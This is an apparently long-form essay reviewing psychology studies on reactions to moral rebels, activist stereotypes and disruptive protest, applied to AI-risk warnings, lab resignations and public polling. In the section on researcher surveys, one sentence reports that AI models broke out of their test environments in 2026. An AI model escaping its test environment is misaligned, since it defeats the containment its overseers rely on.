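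Whether an advocate counts as an outsider depends on whom he seems to be criticising. If he says AI could kill everyone, he criticises nobody in particular, but if he says the labs are reckless, he criticises the people who work there. The intergroup sensitivity effect implies that engineers will take that criticism better from a colleague than from a philosopher or a senator. Research on moral rebels suggests the opposite, because a colleague who resigns has faced the same choice as those who stay. The difference may be that people don't choose their nationality, whereas engineers choose their jobs. If so, being an insider should help most when a colleague criticises company policy and least when he criticises people for staying.

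Even then, criticism that seems fairer may not hurt less. In an earlier experiment by Rösler and colleagues, people reacted more emotionally and defensively to a negative verdict from their own group than to the same verdict from outsiders. An engineer could think Coxon's criticism more reasonable than a senator's and still be angrier about it.

Political outsiders are a different case because they may not be criticising the listener's own group. When Bernie Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence, a Republican voter hears a political opponent criticise AI companies, not Republicans. The intergroup sensitivity effect would apply if she regards building AI fast as her own side's project. Otherwise she may distrust Sanders as she would on taxes. Rösler and colleagues expect reactions to outsiders to be stronger between political camps than between the rather artificial groups in their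 studies, but they didn't test whether stating good intentions would still help between political camps.

The Dutch participants favoured internal critics partly because they thought insiders were better informed, and engineers may discount outsiders for the same reason. A philosopher who has never trained a model may well be wrong about how training works, but he doesn't need that experience to judge whether private companies should take this decision alone.

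## Activist stereotypes and the effects of protest

Many people have a picture of activists before they hear one speak. Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013), in *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, asked Canadian students and Americans recruited online what typical feminists and environmentalists were like. Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, reports that the participants described someone eccentric, militant and unhygienic. Sightline's *who me an environmentalist* (2013) lists "tree-hugger" and "hippie" among the most common descriptions of environmentalists. A listener who sees an AI risk advocate this way may keep her distance because she doesn't want to be that sort of person, even if she believes the warning, doesn't feel accused and suspects no hidden motive.

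### Not wanting to be one of them

To test whether the stereotype reduces support for activists, Bashir and colleagues had undergraduates read about either a "typical" feminist, who took part in rallies, or an "atypical" one, who held social events to raise money. The students then read an article, supposedly by the same woman, about the unfair obstacles women face. Those who had read about the rally-goer tended to see her as more militant and eccentric, and were less inclined to get involved in women's rights themselves. A study of 140 Americans found much the same for environmentalists. Its participants were also less keen to associate with the militant campaigner, which Jarrett reports as a second reason his arguments inspired them less.

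Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists* reports that some participants read about an environmentalist whom the researchers left undefined, and he also motivated people more than the typical one did. This suggests that the stereotype reduces support for activists, and that the results don't only reflect unusually appealing atypical activists. But the stereotype may not be the only cause, because the two feminists also did different things, and some students may dislike rallies. The studies also measured intentions, not behaviour.

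SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, points out that some stereotypes of activists are positive. The popular image of an AI "doomer" is probably closer to a gloomy programmer than to a hippie, but the same reluctance could apply. An engineer might agree with everything in an open letter but not sign it because of who had already signed.

### Extreme tactics and support for a movement

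People also judge activists by how they protest. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, on protests that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less favourable to its central cause. These effects varied little with people's politics or their prior views on the issue.

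Feinberg and colleagues attribute the loss of support to weaker identification, meaning that people see those in the movement as less like themselves. In their last three experiments, participants who thought an action immoral felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and supported it less. Bashir and colleagues found something similar, but in both cases the evidence for these steps is only correlational.

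The dilemma in the title is that the tactics that bring publicity also put people off, which activists seem to underestimate. According to *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the work, activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win public support.

A much larger experiment supports the findings of Feinberg and colleagues. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered test on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and a comparison group provided a baseline. Extreme actions lowered support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel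 companies, with larger drops for more extreme actions.

### Disliking the protesters but not the cause

In other experiments on climate protest, disruptive tactics worsened opinions of the protesters but did not reduce concern about climate change. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies that Jarren Nylund and colleagues reported in 2025, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade with spray paint, aimed at either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop. In both studies, participants considered the blockaders more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less. But in the British study, people who read about the blockade were more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it than those who read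 about the rally.

Nylund and colleagues found no sign that the blockade reduced support for climate action, but a sample of 511 is too small to rule out a small loss. If half the participants read about each kind of protest, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.17 standard deviations.

*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* is a preliminary report on the broadest test so far. Vandeweerdt and her colleagues collected every mainstream British article on a disruptive environmental protest in the two years to October 2025, then drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards those with more readers. Most of the articles concerned Just Stop Oil, a group that blocked roads and oil depots in a campaign against new oil and gas. The researchers randomly assigned 2,573 adults to read one article each and compared them with 649 who read none.

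Reading an article raised the share of people who named the environment as one of Britain's main problems from 13% to 26%. Average support for three environmental policies rose from 47% to 50%. But the share who agreed with "I see myself as an environmentalist" fell from 54% to 49%. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change.

The first of these gains is the least impressive, since almost any article about the environment would bring the environment to mind a few minutes later. The policy gain is more interesting but less certain. A plain comparison of percentages between groups of this size has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 3-point rise must be significant because of a finer measure or a statistical adjustment. The fall in identifying as an environmentalist looks like the reluctance Bashir and colleagues described. As Vandeweerdt suggests,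 some readers may have meant "I'm not like *these* environmentalists", which would do less harm than if they had stopped caring. She leans towards calling the protests beneficial overall. When she and her co-author asked twelve colleagues which result mattered more, six chose policy support, one chose identity and five thought it too uncertain to say.

### When a radical group helps a moderate one

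A radical group could also change how people see moderate groups in the same movement. It might make them look worse by association or more reasonable by comparison. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in experiments with 2,772 people in total.

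Participants read about two groups, one after the other. In the animal rights experiment, some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. All participants read the same description of the second, moderate group, which demonstrated outside factory farms with singing and speeches. The preregistered climate experiment had the same design, with a radical group that damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

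| What participants rated | First group peaceful | First group radical | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group (animal rights) | 3.94 | 2.99 | −0.49 |
| Support for the moderate group (animal rights) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Support for the moderate group (climate) | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate group (climate) | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

The climate experiment used a longer scale, so its averages are higher. In both experiments, the moderate group gained a little support when another group in the same movement was violent. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Neither experiment found harm to the wider cause, such as a drop in people's willingness to eat less meat or in their support for climate policy.

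Simpson and colleagues also varied what the first group wanted. Demanding an end to all human use of animals cut support for that group from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the drop caused by radical tactics, but made no clear difference to support for the moderates. The researchers suspect that outsiders judge a movement more by what its members do than by its mission statement.

They also admit that the design favours their result. People who read about a violent group and, minutes later, a peaceful one will naturally compare the two. If weeks had passed between the readings, people might have remembered only that animal rights campaigners are violent.

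*Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) reports a survey of 1,741 people in Britain, taken just before Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. In the following two weeks, 1,415 of them were surveyed again. People who were aware of the protest became more likely to support Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, according to a Big Issue article by Social Change Lab, the British research group behind the survey. But people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the blockade. Someone who had started following environmental news that month could have noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth for that reason.

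The French experiment found no such benefit to a moderate climate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments, one on a dispute over sustainable catering at a British university and the other on a campaign against fracking in the United States. Radicals raised support for the moderates in the first but only lowered support for themselves in the second. Overall, radicals seem to help moderates slightly in some settings.

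### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they measured. Almost all of them find that people dislike disruptive protesters. They disagree about whether the dislike spreads, though it seems to spread most easily to whatever people associate with the protesters. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Vandeweerdt on news of a Danish motorway blockade and an interrupted snooker match. Readers were more likely to name climate change as a major problem. But people who read about activists blocking a road to stop new motorways were more in favour of building them. The British policies that gained support were general ones, such as phasing out new petrol and diesel cars by 2035.

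If that pattern holds for AI, a blockade in favour of a ban on superintelligence could leave people more worried about AI, more open to licensing rules and less supportive of the ban. A pollster who measured only one of these effects could conclude either that the blockade had worked or that it had backfired.

Feinberg and colleagues compared extreme protests with milder ones, and participants read about both with equal attention. Outside the laboratory, people rarely hear about the milder kind. Even a large peaceful march has difficulty getting coverage, Vandeweerdt told the University of Copenhagen, so the practical alternative to a resented blockade may be a march that nobody notices. Earlier work on radical flanks also used neutral descriptions, whereas news and social media often judge the protesters, as *Do Words Matter* (2026) points out.

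Unpopular protests seem to do less harm to a well-established cause. In April 2022 Social Change Lab had the pollster YouGov survey about 2,000 people in Britain before, during and after a wave of blockades by Just Stop Oil and others. Afterwards 56% opposed the protests and 18% supported them. Yet average support for measures such as ending new oil and gas licences went from 4.61 to 4.67, well within the margin of error. That is fairly good evidence against a large national backlash, although 38% of respondents had heard nothing about the protests, and the war in Ukraine was changing opinions about energy at the same time. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025), a survey experiment on mass obstruction by climate activists, likewise found that people disliked the tactic but that it didn't significantly affect their support for climate goals.

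An animal rights protest had worse results. When the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, in April 2023, it appeared in more than 400 media articles in a single day, and its donations and sign-ups rose sharply. Rogers, Özden and colleagues polled the public before and after. The more people had heard about the protest, the more they had thought about animal welfare, but the less they agreed that society's relationship with animals is broken. The negative effect was limited to people who had cared little about animals beforehand. Among a much smaller group who already cared a great deal, the effect was positive.

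Another reason for the conflict is that laboratory experiments measure a first reaction, usually to an invented group, while the public hears about real groups for years and may get used to them. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, tried to follow the reaction over time in Germany. They used a language model to rate how favourable 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments were to Fridays for Future, the school strike movement. They checked whether the ratings changed after coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked roads.

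For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous month, the odds of a more favourable comment rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. The benefit disappeared over longer periods. The only lasting effect was harmful, as left-leaning readers' support for Fridays for Future grew more slowly with coverage of the radicals than with coverage of Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news articles aren't typical, and politics may have shifted for other reasons. Still, the results suggest that a movement can't predict the effects of a two-year campaign from an experiment run in one afternoon.

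Protests may affect concern about an issue differently from loyalty to a group. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* reports that the share of Germans concerned about climate change rose by about 1 point after peaceful demonstrations and 1.6 points after confrontational protests. The difference between the two was not significant.

### Protest against AI companies

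Protests against AI companies grew during 2026. In July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until they were removed (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). That same week, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests took balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office near Seattle and sang "Happy Rogue Day" (Bishop, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, 2026). A nationwide protest in October called for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026).

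Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people react to such protests, so predictions have to rely on research about other causes. That research suggests the Washington students lost the most goodwill, because occupying an office is one of the tactics the French experiment tested. The singers in pink vests disrupted little, so probably few people thought them immoral. But they fit the stereotype of the eccentric activist, so people might have smiled at them without wanting to join.

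A hunger strike is harder to classify, because Feinberg and colleagues defined extreme protest by harm to others or disruption, and a hunger striker mainly harms himself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a catalogue of disputes over AI, includes a hunger strike by the activist Guido Reichstadter against Anthropic.

The experiments also don't settle how people will see Wynd Kaufmyn. She is a 69-year-old retired teacher who blocked OpenAI's headquarters, and her supporters call her "the Rosa Parks of AI", according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* (2026). Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports that she was sentenced to 14 days. Her tactic fits the image of a militant, though her age and profession don't. In Vandeweerdt's British test, what the activists had done and how the article presented it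 made little detectable difference.

Nylund and colleagues found that participants judged protesters no more kindly for targeting a fossil fuel company than for targeting a shop. The researchers had expected more sympathy for protesters who targeted the company they blamed. Nylund suggested that participants may have seen the company's employees, like the shoppers, as fairly ordinary people. Protesters who block an AI company's door might likewise get no more sympathy than those who block a public road.

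The research on radical flanks applies most directly to two campaign groups. PauseAI wants to pause the development of the most powerful systems and rejects disruptive civil disobedience. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrances of AI companies. If Simpson and colleagues' results also hold for AI protest, Stop AI will make itself unpopular and PauseAI slightly more popular. Stop AI would probably lose more support because of its demand than because of its blockades.

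PauseAI can benefit only if people know it is separate from Stop AI. Friends of the Earth had been famous for decades when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, whereas PauseAI is young and its name is easily confused with Stop AI's. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can weaken or even reverse the benefit by persuading the public that two groups are one. They also suggest that moderates might gain more by openly distancing themselves from the radicals, although they didn't test this. PauseAI would then have to criticise people who share its fears, which some of its own supporters might resent.

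AI researchers who consider joining a protest also worry that they will lose their reputation for objectivity. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* summarises an experiment on protests against oil and gas drilling. The experiment found no evidence that scientists who took part lost credibility compared with scientists who only endorsed the protests. But it included no scientist who did neither, so it can't show whether endorsing the protests had itself reduced credibility. It also found little evidence that the scientists' involvement increased support for the cause.

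## How engineers who build AI react to warnings

The research on self-involvement should apply more directly to engineers at AI companies than to anyone else who read Jacob Coxon's thread, because they have already chosen to stay in the kind of job he resigned from.

In the experiments on moral rebels, onlookers tended to admire the person who refused, while people who had gone along tended not to. If the same pattern holds in AI, an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably like Coxon less than an outsider does. His reason for leaving would probably matter too. A colleague who leaves for a bigger salary implies nothing about the people who stay. Similarly, when the invented student Tim signed a petition to save money, he didn't bother the people who had declined to sign it. So the engineer would probably think less of a colleague who left on principle than of one who left for money,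 even if she would admit that principle is the nobler reason.

Some engineers can also answer Coxon more easily than others. An engineer who thinks extinction is a fantasy can reject his premise without finding fault with him. One who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has to either explain to herself why she still works on AI or decide that he is vain. If this is right, engineers who agree with Coxon should dislike him more than those who think he is wrong.

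The Dutch experiments on gay rights suggest the opposite. Students there admired a refuser whose values they shared, and thought less of themselves. The theories therefore disagree most about the engineers who are worried:

| Source of the reaction | Engineer who shares the worry | Engineer who thinks the danger is tiny | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling accused | Dislikes him most | Thinks him wrong, may resent the accusation | Has little reason to dislike him |
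| Competing for a good name | Dislikes him most if she is known for caring about safety | Has little reason to dislike him | Has little reason to dislike him |
| Sharing his values | Admires him and thinks less of herself | Has little reason to admire him | Admires him if she is worried too |

All of these entries are deductions from experiments on other subjects. They are also hard to check against what engineers say in public, because an engineer can agree with Coxon and still dislike him. A colleague who says publicly that Coxon is right may even belong to the group expected to resent him most.

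### How many researchers are worried

In 2024 Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. With a sample this large, chance error on the 72% is only about 2 points either way. A bigger possible source of error is that researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it.

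If over half of the researchers answered 10% or more, the median answer was at least 10%. In 2022, the median answers to AI Impacts' two questions were 5% for extinction and 10% for loss of control. So the median at least doubled in two years if the newer figure is for extinction, but may hardly have changed if it is for loss of control. Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher now. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because the researchers answered before AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026.

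Most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation, whereas the predictions are about people who build the most advanced models. Alexander says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one or who have quit, but he supports this with well-known names rather than a count. The figures also measure views of AI, not of the people who warn about it. They do show that many researchers are worried, so if sharing the worry leads to resentment, many people could feel it.

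### What Coxon's colleagues said about him

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The day after Coxon's thread he wrote, "Jacob is correct here." Stanciuc quotes him adding that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Lichtenberg reports that Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two safety researchers at Anthropic, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate."

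According to paddo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution", and two of the company's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Dario Amodei also sided mostly with Coxon in remarks to CNN on 13 September.

People inside the companies had kept quiet after earlier resignations, paddo notes. This time they had a better excuse than ever to attack, because Coxon had told more than 100 million viewers that their employers were gambling with people's lives. But the best-known replies supported him. A prediction that insiders would publicly jeer at a colleague who left on principle would have been wrong here.

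However, the replies that Lichtenberg and paddo report came from Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who work on safety. Coxon had just left a job in pretraining, which makes models more capable, and the people still doing that work had the most reason to be offended. A safety researcher can read his thread as a sign that her work matters and needs more time, but a pretraining researcher is more likely to read it as a call for her to stop.

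The replies are better evidence against the idea that competition for status explains the resentment. Safety researchers who stayed have the most status to lose when strangers praise someone for leaving, yet three of them vouched for Coxon's account within two days.

Even so, they said he was right, not that they liked him. Amodei had particular reasons to be gracious, since a chief executive who attacks a popular 27-year-old looks like a bully, and Amodei was giving much the same warning himself. In an interview published the same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, and that "we need to slow down." An employee whose boss talks like this can agree with Coxon without seeming disloyal. Hubinger's reply is more informative, because hardly any company would choose to advertise that it has no plan.

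Public replies can also be a misleading guide to how a company's employees feel. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 admire Coxon, 300 resent him and 400 have no strong feelings. If one in 20 admirers posts about him but only one in 100 of the resentful does, the public will see 15 friendly posts and 3 hostile ones. Resentful employees have good reasons to keep quiet, since sneering at a whistleblower online embarrasses them and their employer.

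According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a "preference cascade", in which people say what they have long believed once enough others are saying it. That would explain why employees were so quiet after Jan Leike resigned in 2024, even if they didn't resent him. But the same process can silence the other side. Once the head of alignment science has said that Coxon is correct, a colleague who can't stand Coxon may feel outnumbered and keep quiet.

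### What employees say together and in private

Two months before Coxon resigned, over 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed the open letter on pacing AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, Lichtenberg reports. With such senior people on the list, ordinary engineers risked little by signing, and nobody had to give up a job. The letter is therefore much better evidence that worry is common inside the companies than that staff approve of colleagues who quit over it.

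Signing the July letter may still have softened engineers' reaction to Coxon, much as a chance to donate softened people's view of ethical shoppers in Zane and colleagues' research. In September, signers could tell themselves that they had done something. If so, they should have been kinder to Coxon than colleagues who hadn't signed. A test of this would have to compare equally worried people, because signers were probably more worried to begin with.

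By November some employees were more pessimistic in private. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, which is close to the temporary ban Coxon had suggested. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

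These sources could have complained anonymously about people like Coxon, but the complaints Mills reports are about executives. Employees feared that their bosses would choose profits over safety, and several thought those bosses had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This makes it unlikely that insiders only pretended to agree with Coxon in September. But Mills was asking about dangerous models, not colleagues who resign, and an engineer who is sick of the warnings has little reason to help a journalist write about them.

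Blaming executives may also make a resignation easier to bear. An engineer who sees the executives as the reckless ones can accept everything Coxon wrote without feeling that he was writing about her. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people take part in something they would normally condemn without condemning themselves. One way is to pass the responsibility up to their superiors. The engineer's complaint about her bosses may still be accurate, since they decide when to release a model and she doesn't.

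### Hostility from the rest of the field

Coxon did meet hostility from other people in AI. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) complained that "many factions of AI" had scapegoated Coxon, using personal details and his account's metadata. More established researchers who knew him had come to his defence. Lambert doesn't identify the factions, which may have included investors and commentators as well as engineers.

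If many of the attackers were engineers at other companies, that would weaken the self-involvement theory. Coxon had accused OpenAI and Anthropic by name, so people who worked elsewhere had less reason to feel accused. Knowing Coxon could explain the difference instead, because researchers who knew him had grounds to trust his motives, while strangers had to guess. Engineers elsewhere may also be less worried about AI. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, writes that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees, and a company founded on concern about AI presumably attracts people who share it. The friendly replies may therefore be weak evidence of how engineers would treat a colleague who resigned from a company where few people take the danger seriously.

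People can disagree with a warning without disliking the person who gives it. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and he expects that using AI to speed up AI research will bring far smaller gains than many insiders predict. Yet he describes Coxon as sincere and well-intentioned, and the personal attacks on him as unhelpful. The engineer imagined earlier had the opposite reaction, agreeing with a resignation thread but unable to stand its writer.

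Lambert is harder on the employees who stayed. He writes that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree that people at the labs have a "religious energy" and are out of touch, especially at Anthropic. This sounds a little like what meat-eaters say about vegetarians, and it could have the same cause, if engineers elsewhere suspect that Anthropic's staff think themselves more responsible than everyone else. It could equally be a fair description of people who spend all day with colleagues who expect superintelligence soon. Either way, friends at other companies can see an engineer who has stayed at Anthropic as self-righteous, while she comes across as compromised in Coxon's thread.

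A colleague who objects but stays may provoke more anger than one who resigns. Alexander describes years of this at OpenAI, where Amodei led a faction that put safety first and opposed Greg Brockman's more commercial one. Amodei usually lost, and he kept insisting that their work was too dangerous to release. Alexander writes of "constant backstabbing". The hostility ran both ways, and a feud between senior figures is weak evidence of how engineers treat each other. But it shows a practical reason for resentment that the laboratory experiments leave out. The rebel in the detective game couldn't stop anyone else from accusing a suspect, whereas an objector inside a company can delay a product or take staff from another team. Colleagues can resent that even if they never feel judged.

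### Agreeing with the warning and staying

An engineer can accept Coxon's warning and still have a good reason to stay, so she doesn't have to either dislike him or think less of herself. Coxon described the usual reason in his thread, writing that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves."

Hubinger's reply fits this description. He agreed with Coxon about the danger, said Anthropic was trying its best, and stayed. Amodei did something similar on a larger scale with his plan to slow the industry without halting training, which, as paddo points out, accepted the diagnosis but rejected the remedy. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved thinks a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least.

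Zarkesh explains how such a belief can grow. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, eventually led a team that built its internal research infrastructure, and left about three months before he published his letter in November 2026. He argues that if you think your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead starts to look altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify if they keep it ahead.

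He says that Anthropic's strategy changed in this way. The company was first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. He says good intentions don't protect an employee from this reasoning and may even make it more persuasive.

If a more careless company really would take the lead, careful people who stay may make everyone safer, so it would be unfair to dismiss the argument as an excuse just because it is comforting. People who leave also have a decision to justify. Zarkesh writes that his reservations hardened after he left, during hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. He attributes this to getting an outside view. A former colleague could reply that someone who has just given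 up a senior job will naturally look for signs that he was right to go. Both explanations could be correct, and neither shows whether Anthropic makes the world safer.

Engineers' reasons for staying at AI companies may also explain why the laboratory results don't apply well to them. Participants in the detective game learned from the rebel that there was something to object to, and they had a few minutes to react. Many people at AI companies knew the objection before they took the job. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), a long essay, discusses in part whether people who care about safety should work at such companies. Carlsmith published it about two weeks before he started at Anthropic, after years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, investigating how dangerous advanced AI might be. Someone who has already answered an objection in public has less to fear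 from the next person who raises it.

The same belief can support either quitting or staying. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues describe the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). An engineer who believes this might decide that she can't go on helping, or that she has a duty to stay.

Some people who leave make it clear that they have felt the same pressure as those who stay. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", Global News reported. He included himself by writing "our", and he also said he was proud of his work there. Readers who had stayed could take this as a confession as much as an accusation, though it is not known how they did take it.

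### Telling the explanations apart

The explanation that best fits the public replies is that engineers agree with Coxon but have sound reasons to stay in their jobs. They could also resent him, because a person in that position can still be bothered whenever a stranger calls Coxon brave. The theory predicts dislike, but nearly everything engineers have said in public is about whether he was right.

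A researcher could anonymously survey employees of frontier labs and, for comparison, AI engineers at companies that don't build frontier models. Half of each group would read about an engineer who left a frontier lab over safety, and half about one who left it for a better-paid job. Everyone would then say how likeable the engineer is, whether he is right about AI, and how satisfied they are with themselves. The researcher would ask them how dangerous AI is several weeks earlier, so that the story couldn't influence those answers.

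If lab employees feel accused, they should prefer the man who left for money, while the other engineers prefer the man who left on principle. The most worried lab employees should prefer the well-paid man most strongly. If shared values matter more, the worried employees should like the principled man best and be less satisfied with themselves after reading about him. If their reasons for staying protect them, they should think well of both him and themselves. The researcher could test that last idea by asking some of the employees to write down why they stay before they read the story. If the idea is right, those employees should judge the principled man more kindly than the rest do. Self-affirmation has replicated poorly, so the difference would probably be small.

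The survey would need a lot of people because the important result is the difference in how much the man's reason for leaving matters to lab employees and to other engineers. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 126 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 250 lab employees in all. Detecting a difference half that size would require about 1,000 lab employees, nearly as many as signed the July letter.

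The companies already have a kind of evidence that is easier to gather, their internal messages from the week of 8 September. Employees wrote these for each other rather than for millions of strangers on X, and the messages between pretraining researchers would show how people who do Coxon's old job talked about him after he left.

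## How the public reacts, and who attacks the people who warn

Almost nobody who read Jacob Coxon's thread has trained an AI model, so most readers resemble the onlookers in the experiments on moral rebels, who mostly liked the rebel. If those results carry over to AI, the public should feel little resentment towards people who resign from AI companies, and may well admire them.

Other explanations of the resentment don't require people to have worked on AI. Someone can suspect an executive's motives for warning about his own product without having a guilty conscience, so the public will probably distrust him about as readily as engineers do. People who bring bad news are likely to be disliked most when the news is plausible and unexpected, so a public that already expects the worst will probably dislike them less. If stereotypes put people off activists, many will agree with the warnings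 but stay away from the marches.

### Warnings that condemn using AI

Members of the public become involved when a warning condemns something they do themselves. In October 2025, 58% of the 1,770 American adults surveyed by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) had used an AI chatbot. Of those, 85% had found chatbots helpful, and a third used them frequently or every day. A campaigner who calls the labs reckless doesn't accuse these users, but one who says that every subscription pays for the race to superintelligence accuses the subscribers. They are then in much the same position as meat-eaters having lunch with a vegetarian.

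SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) comes close to such an accusation. It describes a reader who learns that a senior safety researcher thinks AI has more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, and who then asks a chatbot to summarise a document, perhaps within the hour. Many readers will recognise themselves in this. Some may feel caught out and decide the writer is sanctimonious, even if they share his fears.

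The closest parallel to a vegetarian is someone who refuses to use AI on principle. Suppose two colleagues decline to let a chatbot draft a report. Anna says she writes faster without it, and Beth says nobody should support the companies that make it. If people judge them as they judged the invented student Tim, colleagues who use chatbots will prefer Anna, while colleagues who have never had to decide whether to use one will prefer Beth.

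But the parallel with vegetarians is loose. Vegetarians are a small minority, whereas 42% of the people in the Yahoo/YouGov survey had never used a chatbot, though presumably few of them had refused on principle. What counts as normal also depends on what the chatbot is used for. In the same survey, 83% thought a romantic relationship with a chatbot was unacceptable, so most people would agree with someone who refuses one. And if Beth's refusal leaves her colleagues with more work, they can resent it without feeling judged.

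People may also feel that they have little choice about using AI. In *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026), Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, describes a British survey by her institute in which 70 per cent of respondents said it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. Many employers and phone makers have built it into the tools people use every day. Meat-eaters don't have this excuse, because they can usually order something else. Having the excuse may keep AI users from feeling accused by someone like Beth, but it could also make her more annoying, because she shows that refusing is possible.

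### What people believe about the danger

A year before Coxon resigned, 53% of Americans in the Yahoo/YouGov survey already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity at some point. The question had no "not sure" option, so people with no opinion had to answer one way or the other.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, but 63% thought it would likely become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least 24% must have said both. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, which is less than the share who expected it to destroy humanity. That question let people say they were unsure or expected an equal mix of good and bad, which explains part of the gap. Still, many respondents were probably expressing unease rather than making a forecast.

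The Pew Research Center found similar unease when it surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Jobs were a big part of this concern, with 71% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades and only 5% expecting it to add any.

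Two pollsters asked about human survival soon after Coxon's resignation. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% at least somewhat likely |
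| POLITICO, September 2026 | How big the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% at least somewhat concerned |

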